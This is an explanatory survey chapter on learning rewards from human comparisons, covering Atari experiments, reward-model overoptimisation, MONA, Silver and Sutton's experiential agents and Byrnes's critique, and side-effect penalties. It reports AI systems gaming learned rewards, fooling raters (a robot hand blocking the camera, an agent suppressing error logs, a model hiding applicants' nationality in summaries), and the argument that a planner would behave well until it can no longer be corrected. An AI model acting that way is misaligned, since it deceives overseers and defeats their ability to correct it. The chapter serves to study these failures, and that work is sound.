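### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are of little use if the agent's clips all look equally bad, as they do when it can't find its way out of the first room of a game. To get around this, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the agent to imitate a few games played by an expert tester in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agent then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons as before, most of them from a synthetic rater. In some experiments, the software also added labels automatically by ranking a clip from the demonstrations above one from the early agent.

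The table gives average scores for that last version. The agent in the final column had the same demonstrations and the game's true reward.

| Game | Human tester | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
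| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven games according to the paper's abstract, and in all but Private Eye according to its detailed results. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, although their human player lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

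Real raters did worse than the synthetic one in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some of this came from mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of labels, and some came from raters trying to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent sometimes let a ball drop to score an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they sensibly penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, but the agent became passive.

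### Training against a fixed reward model

The three processes run together so that the reward model keeps getting labels on the agent's behavior as it improves. In one test, Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the beginning, from a synthetic rater, and then trained the agent on the resulting reward model. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labeled clips came from an agent that played badly, so the reward model had no labels on competent play and had learned only part of what matters in Pong.

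Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder version of this test. They took reward models from *successful* runs, which had been trained on labels of good play as well as bad, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. The frozen models did not help significantly in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They found behaviour that the frozen model rewarded very highly, and their true score collapsed as the predicted reward rose.

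When labelling continued during training, episodes of this kind were only temporary. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and raters marked it down. The Atari evidence therefore supports reward learning with continued human labelling, and counts strongly against training a reward model once and then optimising against it indefinitely.

It is less clear that a person could keep up with a general agent. In the experiments with human raters, people labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps in that time. This delay is harmless in a simulator, but an agent that keeps learning in a real kitchen could discover an exploit and use it many times before anyone saw a clip of it. Both teams also asked for fewer and fewer labels as training went on. Christiano and colleagues chose this schedule to have a good reward model from the start while still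 collecting some labels on the new situations the agent reached as it learned. The continually adapting agent that Silver and Sutton want would keep reaching new situations, so its raters could probably never cut back on labelling.

### Large and small mistakes

A comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues note that a clip worth 10 compared with one worth 11 produces the same label as 10 compared with 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the values in between. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface for air and to deliver rescued divers. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the labels didn't show how much more a delivery was worth than shooting another enemy.

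This gap is serious for safety. A rater would correctly label a chipped plate worse than a clean one, and a kitchen fire worse than a chipped plate. If the reward model spaces these three outcomes evenly, an agent may accept a small risk of fire to save a few plates. Fires will also be rare in the clips, so few labels will correct the error.

One remedy is to ask people why they prefer a clip. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had people compare clips from a car-racing game and state whether safety was the reason for their choice. In the simplest version, the reward model is trained to give the preferred clip a probability of 0.75 if the reason was ordinary, and 1 if the other clip was unsafe. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model reaches 0.75 when the clips' summed rewards differ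 by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, but it can never reach 1, so training keeps pushing the sums further apart. Unsafe behaviour therefore ends up with a much lower reward.

The method of Kazantzidis and colleagues also avoids real accidents during training. It learns a simulator from recordings of driving, and a person then drives in that simulator for a few minutes, crashes included, to produce the clips. They found that the reasons people gave for their preferences can make the final agent significantly safer, though performance or other aspects of safety may suffer. But the dangers in the experiments were grass, potholes and other cars, which the designers had listed in advance as reasons a person could give.

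### Methods that need fewer labels

Much of the later work is aimed at getting more out of each label. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) first let the agent explore without any reward, encouraging it to reach states unlike those it had already visited. This exploration makes the first labels more informative, because a new agent that merely twitches gives a rater little to compare. The system also stores all past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can reuse old data.

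With these changes, the one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in 2017. In another test, a simulated walker trained on a hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human labels were enough to teach it to use both. The researchers again rated the behaviour themselves, and their larger benchmark tests used a synthetic rater. Still, an 18-fold reduction on a comparable task is large, and the exploration phase suits an agent that can practise easily in simulation.

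Other methods also use knowledge from outside the comparisons. *UBP2* (2026) mentions reward models pretrained on similar tasks and systems that start from demonstrations, but its own method uses neither and learns only from its own experience and people's preferences. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes first learning a compact description of the environment from unlabelled data, so that less has to be learned from the labels. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) got the best results when few labels were available by pairing items the way a Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players.

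These savings matter more for a general agent than for a single game. If each of XLand's 3.4 million tasks needed its own reward model with 700 labels at four seconds each, the labelling would take one person about 1,300 working years. At 50 labels per task, it would still take more than 90 years. So a general agent needs a single reward model that covers many tasks, including tasks that have no labels.

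DeepMind built something like this for a simulated playhouse, where a person gives an agent instructions such as putting a tissue roll in the bath. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that clip comparison didn't fit because two sessions with different rooms and instructions are too dissimilar for a person to say which went better. Raters instead watched one session at a time and marked the moments when the agent got closer to its goal or made a mistake. The reward model used the same type of formula to learn a score for each moment of a session, and the agent's reward was the change in that score.

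The resulting agent succeeded more than 90% as often as people in the same role. But training the reward model took 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute sessions, about 30,000 hours of play. The reward model also started as a copy of an agent that had learned by imitating people, and it took in the dialogue as well as the images. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for a few tasks did well on automatic tests of those tasks but struggled with real people, so the human judgements added something the programmers had not managed to write down.

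### From clips to language models

The method became much more important outside robotics, as the basis of RLHF for language models. People compare two answers to the same request, as contractors compared clips for Christiano and colleagues. A reward model is fitted to these comparisons, and the language model is then trained to score well on it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) traces the approach to Christiano and colleagues and calls it a key component in aligning language models with what people expect.

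The basic method has changed little. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) still describes RLHF as a central stage of training after a model has learned from text, and pairwise comparison as the standard way to learn the reward. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say the popular approach is to pick pairs at random and fit the Bradley-Terry model. This is the same formula used in 2017, with a simpler way of choosing pairs.

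This is good evidence that reward learning can scale to very capable systems that do a wide range of tasks. No other technique from the deep RL period has been tested at anything like this scale. However, as in *Safe RLHF*, the models had first learned from human text. The reward model is normally itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a number instead of a word, so it starts with human concepts such as injury and fear. The comparisons only have to teach it which of these concepts should count, and how much.

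### A reward model without human concepts

Each Atari reward model started with no prior knowledge. It was a small network with random weights that took in four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and it had to learn from the labels both what was on the screen and which parts of it mattered. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 5,500 choices carry about as much information as 700 characters of plain text. That may be enough to teach a network what matters in Pong, but it isn't enough to teach what frightens a toddler to a network that has no concept of a toddler.

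A general agent would start with more knowledge than an Atari network. Through years of simulated experience, it would have learned without labels to recognise objects, predict collisions and follow movement, and a reward model could build on that. Ibarz and colleagues tried this on a small scale with little success. Features from a network already trained to classify photographs helped only slightly, and copying the policy's weights into the reward model destabilised training. But they used 2018 networks, and the savings in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* suggest that better learning from unlabelled data does reduce raters' work.

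It is harder to tell which concepts the simulator can teach. An agent needs accurate concepts of weight, heat and breakage to succeed in a good physics simulator, so a few labels could probably attach a penalty to each. But if the simulated toddler is just a moving cylinder that mustn't be touched, the agent has no use for a concept of fear, and the labels would have to teach it from scratch. With too few labels, the reward model will learn some simpler pattern that fits the clips, such as the distance to a small moving object. The agent may then keep its distance and still terrify the child with a carving knife. A rater who saw that clip could correct the behaviour, but each correction covers only one case, while a language model could connect it with what people have written about frightening children.

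Engineers could get round this by using a text-trained model as the judge. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, takes the person's place in comparing two pictures of the scene against a description of the goal. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that learned from scores given by Gemini, which rated videos of its attempts from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The team had adjusted the rubric to agree with a small set of human preferences. In a game that was new to it, the agent went from passing fewer than a quarter of a set of tasks to passing them all. Gemini also scored that test, so part of the gain could have come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly. But in a second experiment, in which Gemini also set the practice tasks, the trained agent got much further through the game than the original agent when people gave the instructions.

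*Preference VLM* (2025) reports that a common way of getting rewards from these models is often too coarse for tasks such as handling objects, and recommends correcting the model with human feedback. If nobody corrects the model while the agent trains, the setup is the same as the one that failed in Hero and Private Eye, except that the reward model is far better and the optimiser may be far better too.

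An agent trained in simulation could learn its abilities by trial and error and get its reward from a model trained on human text. This seems more promising than learning human concepts from clip labels alone, though it gives up some of the independence from human data that attracts investors to the approach. A strict ban on human data would also rule out learning from human comparisons.

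## When the overseer cannot judge the behaviour

Reward learning works only if the overseer can tell good behaviour from bad in a clip. This is usually easy in an Atari game, where nearly everything that matters appears on the screen within a second or two. With a household robot, the owner may be in another room when it breaks a plate, and a faulty oven repair may not show for months. A capable robot may also behave in ways unlike anything the raters have judged before.

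### What the camera leaves out

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. On video this looked like a grasp and fooled the people rating it. Training reinforced whatever the raters chose, and lining up a hand is easier than closing it around something, so the robot could learn the trick without any notion of a camera or a person watching. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

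That remedy took little effort, but someone had to notice the trick first, and raters see very little of what an agent does. The clips used to teach the backflip total at most an hour of footage, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what reward learning does when the rater sees only part of what happens. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true total reward of an episode $\vec s$, and $O(\vec s)$ what the person sees of it. From this the person forms a belief $B$ about what may have happened, and compares episodes by their expected reward under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the *apparent* reward, up to a constant:

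$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s\,'}B\big(\vec s\,'\mid O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s\,').$$

Let $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average true and apparent reward of a policy $\pi$. Some episodes look better than they are, and $E^+(\pi)$ is the average overestimate. Others look worse, and $E^-(\pi)$ is the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

RL on the learned reward searches for the policy that appears best, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ doesn't appear optimal. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than $\pi^*$ but a lower $J$, so $E^+-E^-$ must be larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. This means the person overestimates $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ more than $\pi^*$, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification.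 In overjustification, the agent gives up real reward to make a good impression.

Both can happen with a single fragile dish. Suppose that when the robot tries to wash the dish, it succeeds half the time and breaks it otherwise. A clean dish is worth 4 and a broken one −6, or −8 if the robot hides the shards where someone may cut a hand. Leaving the dish unwashed in the cupboard is worth 0. The owner sees only the drying rack and any shards left in view, so an empty rack with no visible shards could mean an unwashed dish or hidden shards. A trusting owner puts the chance of hidden shards at 10 per cent and a suspicious one at 90 per cent.

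| What the robot does | True value | Apparent value to a trusting owner | Apparent value to a suspicious owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dish in the cupboard | 0 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| Washes it, leaves any shards in view | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Washes it, hides any shards | −2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

The robot should leave the dish alone. With the trusting owner it learns to hide the shards, which is the worst of the three policies. With the suspicious owner it learns to wash the dish in full view, although this breaks the dish half the time.

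Lang and colleagues tested examples with the same structure. Their agent installed software, and a simulated person read only the log. When the person wasn't suspicious enough, the agent learned to suppress error messages. In a second task, where the person distrusted a lack of output, it learned to produce long logs that the person would rather not have read.

One possible correction is to give the learning algorithm an exact description of what the person believes on seeing each log. In four small test cases, ordinary reward learning always produced a suboptimal policy, while the corrected version found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to suppress errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the person would mind the suppression.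 The correction also requires a full description of the person's beliefs, which nobody has for a real person.

Real people make the same kind of mistake when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a language model's answers. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for questions about long texts and 18.3 per cent for programming problems.

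Simulation helps because engineers can show a rater the simulated kitchen from any angle, or display the state of the gas pipe behind the wall. Lang and colleagues' theorem does not apply if the rater sees everything relevant. But somebody has to know that the pipe is relevant, and the rater loses these extra views when the agent starts work in a real house.

### Consequences that arrive late

Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips to save human time. Earlier researchers had used whole episodes, and the switch to clips yielded about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. At the contractors' pace, 700 comparisons take about three quarters of an hour. If the rater had to watch an hour of behaviour to judge each of the two clips in a comparison, 700 comparisons would take 1,400 hours, or 175 eight-hour days.

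Playing the video faster would help a rater judge a long, dull task such as cleaning an oven, but not a badly sealed pipe that drips for months before anyone smells the mould. To judge the pipe, the rater needs either to foresee the damage or to have help assessing the work.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using other agents to help people judge behaviour. In recursive reward modelling, people first train agents by ordinary reward learning on tasks they can judge unaided. These agents then help people judge a more capable agent, which can in turn help train the next. To assess a new computer chip, for example, a person might use one agent to measure its speed in simulation, another to estimate how hot it gets and a third to look for security flaws. For the oven repair, helper agents could test the wiring and predict how the seal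 will age. If they cut the time per comparison from two hours to five minutes, 700 comparisons would take 58 hours.

The proposal assumes that checking a result is usually easier than producing it, and that the checking can be split into tasks easier than the original. Both assumptions are plausible for an oven, but less so for the gradual change that leaves an elderly owner unable to cook, where it isn't clear what the helpers should measure. Errors can also build up, because a helper with a faulty reward passes its mistakes on to every agent it helps to train.

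Researchers have tested parts of the idea on language models. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in a summary when a model suggested criticisms. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one layer of help with text. Neither team trained a succession of increasingly capable helpers, which is the recursive part of the idea, and neither tested an agent acting in a physical or simulated world. Helpers must also explain their findings to people, so a company that ruled out human data would probably find them hard to train.

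### Approving steps before seeing the results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later. Ordinary RL credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so it can discover such a plan even if no person understands it. MONA instead credits an action with the overseer's forecast of its later consequences, in place of the consequences themselves.

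MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. In each state, training favours the action

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only one whose separate steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards. It still has an incentive to make its present action look good.

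The MONA gridworld contains two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so a far-sighted agent can earn more by blocking the camera. Agents that optimised over a long horizon did so. The MONA agent, which had a horizon of one step, pushed in a single box as intended.

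The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the overseer in effect knew the answer. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizon was long enough for the task but too short for the hack. The experiment is good evidence that cutting off long-range credit removes this kind of hack, but it doesn't show whether people could give good enough approval for a long task.

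Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments in which a language model did a task in two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs then passed. With the same supervision, MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

In the other test, the model summarised a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, but it did not under MONA. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model also hid nationality this way in a run where a mistake had turned the penalty into a reward. The model probably tended not to mention nationality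 from the start, so the test is weak evidence on whether monitoring causes concealment.

The overseer must not base approval on results. In one variant of the loan task, a frozen model completed the task after each summary and the score of its decision served as the approval, and the hidden signals came back. This restriction makes late consequences harder to handle. An overseer who doesn't know that a certain sealant fails in cold weather will approve of it each time, and may not use the failures to correct that approval.

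Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA reduces performance and don't recommend it for present systems. They doubt that it could produce AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time. The loss in performance could be very large for a simulation-trained general agent, because its backers hope for such unforeseen strategies and because experiments like AdA's lead to reward only later.

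### Optimising beyond what the reward model knows

Optimisation can move an agent away from the behaviour its reward model learned from, and its true score may then fall, as it did with the frozen reward models in Atari. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgements, which would have cost too much, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked its score from the large one.

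They measured how far the policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by $d=\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, which uses the same measure of difference between policies that CPO keeps small. For RL, the change in the true score fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. All the improvement is gone at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for example, the true score peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and is back where it began at about 12.2. The score from the smaller reward model gives no warning, because it keeps rising.

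Larger reward models and more training data made the peak higher. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but it is mildly reassuring that, at a given distance, it didn't exploit the reward model noticeably more than a smaller one did.

The reassurance doesn't carry over well to an agent trained from scratch. A language model starts out imitating human text, so its initial behaviour is already fairly sensible, and engineers can stop training early or penalise it for moving too far from that behaviour. A new simulation-trained agent moves at random, so keeping it close to its initial behaviour would keep it useless.

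*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides evidence from RL agents in simulators, although their faulty rewards were hand-written rather than learned. More capable agents, such as those with larger networks or longer training, often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, smaller networks let cars merge onto the motorway. A larger network learned to hold up the merging cars so that the rest could drive fast, which tests on weaker agents would not have predicted.

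Later measurements on language models confirm the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, often before training had gone through the data once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several reward models and made the policy satisfy the more pessimistic ones (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Together with a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy, this prevented over-optimisation in their RL experiments without any loss of performance. However, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the reward models tend to share errors (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023).

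### Judging behaviour that hasn't happened

Another remedy is to search for the reward model's errors before the agent acts on them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It first uses recorded experience to learn a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. It then generates episodes with this model, a person labels what happens in them, and the reward model learns from the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

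The software invents episodes by searching for four kinds: those the reward model rates very highly, those it rates very low, those on which several reward models disagree, and those unlike anything the person has already labelled. The highly rated episodes are the most useful against reward hacking. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to a kitchen with every plate behind the fridge, the search should produce that scene, and the person can give it a low score before any robot tries it.

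Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game with image input. Its reward models worked better in changed environments than those from earlier methods, and it corrected reward hacking before deployment. However, the labels came from simulated users, and both environments were simple.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people in a first-person 3D world, where the agent had to collect apples without going over an edge. Contractors first explored the world safely, and a network learned from their recordings to generate video of what would happen next. Contractors then gave feedback on generated videos, which was used to train a second model, and the agent planned its actions with both models. It behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as an agent trained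 by ordinary RL.

This is a large improvement, and all the data came from people. The method also suits a simulation-trained agent better than most of the period's techniques, because such an agent either already has a simulator or learns a predictive model as it becomes capable. But the generated scenes can only be as good as the model, and a model trained only on careful people's behaviour has little basis for generating realistic mistakes. The method also doesn't solve the first difficulty, because a person who can't tell that a real repair is bad won't spot a bad generated one either.

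### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, draw a different conclusion from the limits of human judgement. They object to rewards based on "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before its consequences are known. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, so human opinion limits its performance. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the action, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material. A person's report can also count as grounded if it concerns a consequence, so a rating from someone who has eaten a cake is a better reward than one from an expert who has only read the recipe.

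A single signal of this type wouldn't make an agent do what its users want, as they recognise. They therefore sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the combination. If $\phi$ stands for the network's weights and $U$ for the user's feedback, the scheme amounts to

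$$\max_{\phi}\;U(\pi_\phi)\quad\text{where}\quad\pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent practises on plentiful grounded signals at the lower level, while a small amount of human feedback steers the upper one.

Silver and Sutton argue that continual learning could make agents safer in some ways. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or society changes, and it can notice that its behaviour is distressing people and stop. A faulty reward could also be corrected. In the standard thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Silver and Sutton reply that signs of human concern would change the reward long before that point. People manage each other's goals similarly, by revising a target when they see someone gaming it.

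They also concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. The last safeguard they suggest is that real experiments take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement. This safeguard applies least to an agent trained mainly in simulation, where millions of trials can run overnight.

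### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of this type of agent, agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn by RL from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the scheme would produce agents that are indifferent to human welfare and cooperate only while it suits them.

He first considers what would literally maximise the proposed rewards. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could force the user to exercise, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the result of a Spanish exam in five years could acquire money and copies of itself in case they are useful, or bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the person who provides it.

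In his view, the upper level of the scheme doesn't help because it only chooses among rewards of this kind. He imagines user feedback adjusting the weights of a hundred signals, and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of weights would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, no method of choosing among them can make it safe.

He then explains why RL researchers could miss the danger. At present they train an agent, see what it does wrong, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working, and making money, for quite a while. But a sufficiently good planner will foresee that its programmers may switch it off or change its reward, and will plan around this. It may then behave well until correction is no longer possible. Silver and Sutton's answer to the paperclip problem depends on the same cycle of error and correction, so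 it would also fail with such a planner.

Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee safe behaviour. The agent chooses between plans using a learned estimate of their value, and this estimate can be wrong about a plan unlike any it has tried. The reward normally corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or altered its own reward.

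Byrnes does take the apparent kindness of present language models as some evidence of real kindness, because they pick up much of their behaviour by imitating people, most of whom care about others to some extent. An agent that learns from experience alone doesn't copy what it observes. When it sees a person queueing politely, it learns what queueing achieves, and it will queue only if that serves a goal it already has.

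A defender of the scheme could argue that an agent's values form while it is still too weak to coerce anyone. Its clumsy attempts at manipulation would get bad feedback, and it might learn to avoid manipulation in general. The Atari experiments offer some support, since exploits didn't last when people kept labelling. But those agents had no information about the labelling, and the raters could see what had gone wrong. With the robot hand, the raters missed the deception and gave it good feedback, so feedback alone would have reinforced it.

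The proposal therefore does not yet solve the problem of an agent that can influence its own feedback, and Byrnes is right to stress this. But he goes too far in calling hidden hostility all but certain. He shows that a far-sighted agent pursuing its measured reward would have reason to deceive, but how closely a trained agent's goals follow that reward is an open empirical question. Silver himself said, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

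Byrnes argues that rewarding only short-term results would weaken the motive to seize control but also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He finds MONA too limiting for the same reason. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since something in the human brain makes most people care about one another, but nobody yet understands that part of the brain well enough to write it as code.

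## How side-effect penalties work and what they achieved

Most of the earlier techniques need someone to name a harm in advance or recognise it in a clip. A side-effect penalty avoids both requirements by reducing the kitchen robot's reward for any change it makes to its surroundings, so the designers don't have to anticipate harm to the vase. They still have to choose a baseline to compare the kitchen with and a way to measure the difference.

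### Reward minus distance from a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such penalties in a general form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures the distance between the two, and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

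The kitchen robot's direct route through the vase was worth 0.024 more than the detour. If the discounted penalties for breaking the vase exceed 0.024, the detour is better. Breaking eggs for an omelette is just as irreversible, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, and one of their gridworlds shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In it, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone for the rest of the 20 steps.

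The simplest baseline is the starting state, in which the vase is whole. Breaking the vase would take the world further from that state, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. But this baseline also penalizes changes the agent didn't cause, which can lead the agent to prevent them. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

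The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner's meal is part of this baseline, so the agent has no reason to prevent it, but the broken vase is part of it too. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step on which the actual state differs from the baseline. The vase would have broken at step 5, but the agent rescues it at step 3. If the agent then leaves the vase alone, the two states differ from step 3 to step 20, and the total penalty is 18. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 8, the total is only 5. The agent keeps the reward of 50 either way, so it should rescue the vase and then destroy it, a behaviour called offsetting.

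The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its actual actions except the last, and done nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it collects the reward. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

However, a vase doesn't break at the moment the agent sets it on the belt, and by the time it does, the breakage is part of the stepwise baseline. To catch such delayed effects, the software has to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. This requires a model of the environment and a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would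 lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

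With $\gamma_r$ slightly below 1, reachability falls as more steps are needed to get from $s_t$ to $s'_t$. It is the highest probability of ever reaching $s'_t$ when $\gamma_r=1$. The "unreachability" measure, $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, is at its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty.

Relative reachability instead averages over all the states the agent might want to get to:

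$$d_{RR}(x;b)=\frac1n\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the actual state, $b$ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all $n$ states $y$ of the environment.

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places in a room with three vases, each either whole or broken. The room has $10\times2^3=80$ states. With $\gamma_r=1$, breaking one vase puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, so the distance from the starting state is 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only 10 states reachable, and the distance is 0.875. The distance therefore grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds less than the one before. The first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and in a room with a hundred vases the last ninety together would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, possibly learned from human feedback, because people care much more about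 reaching some states than others.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

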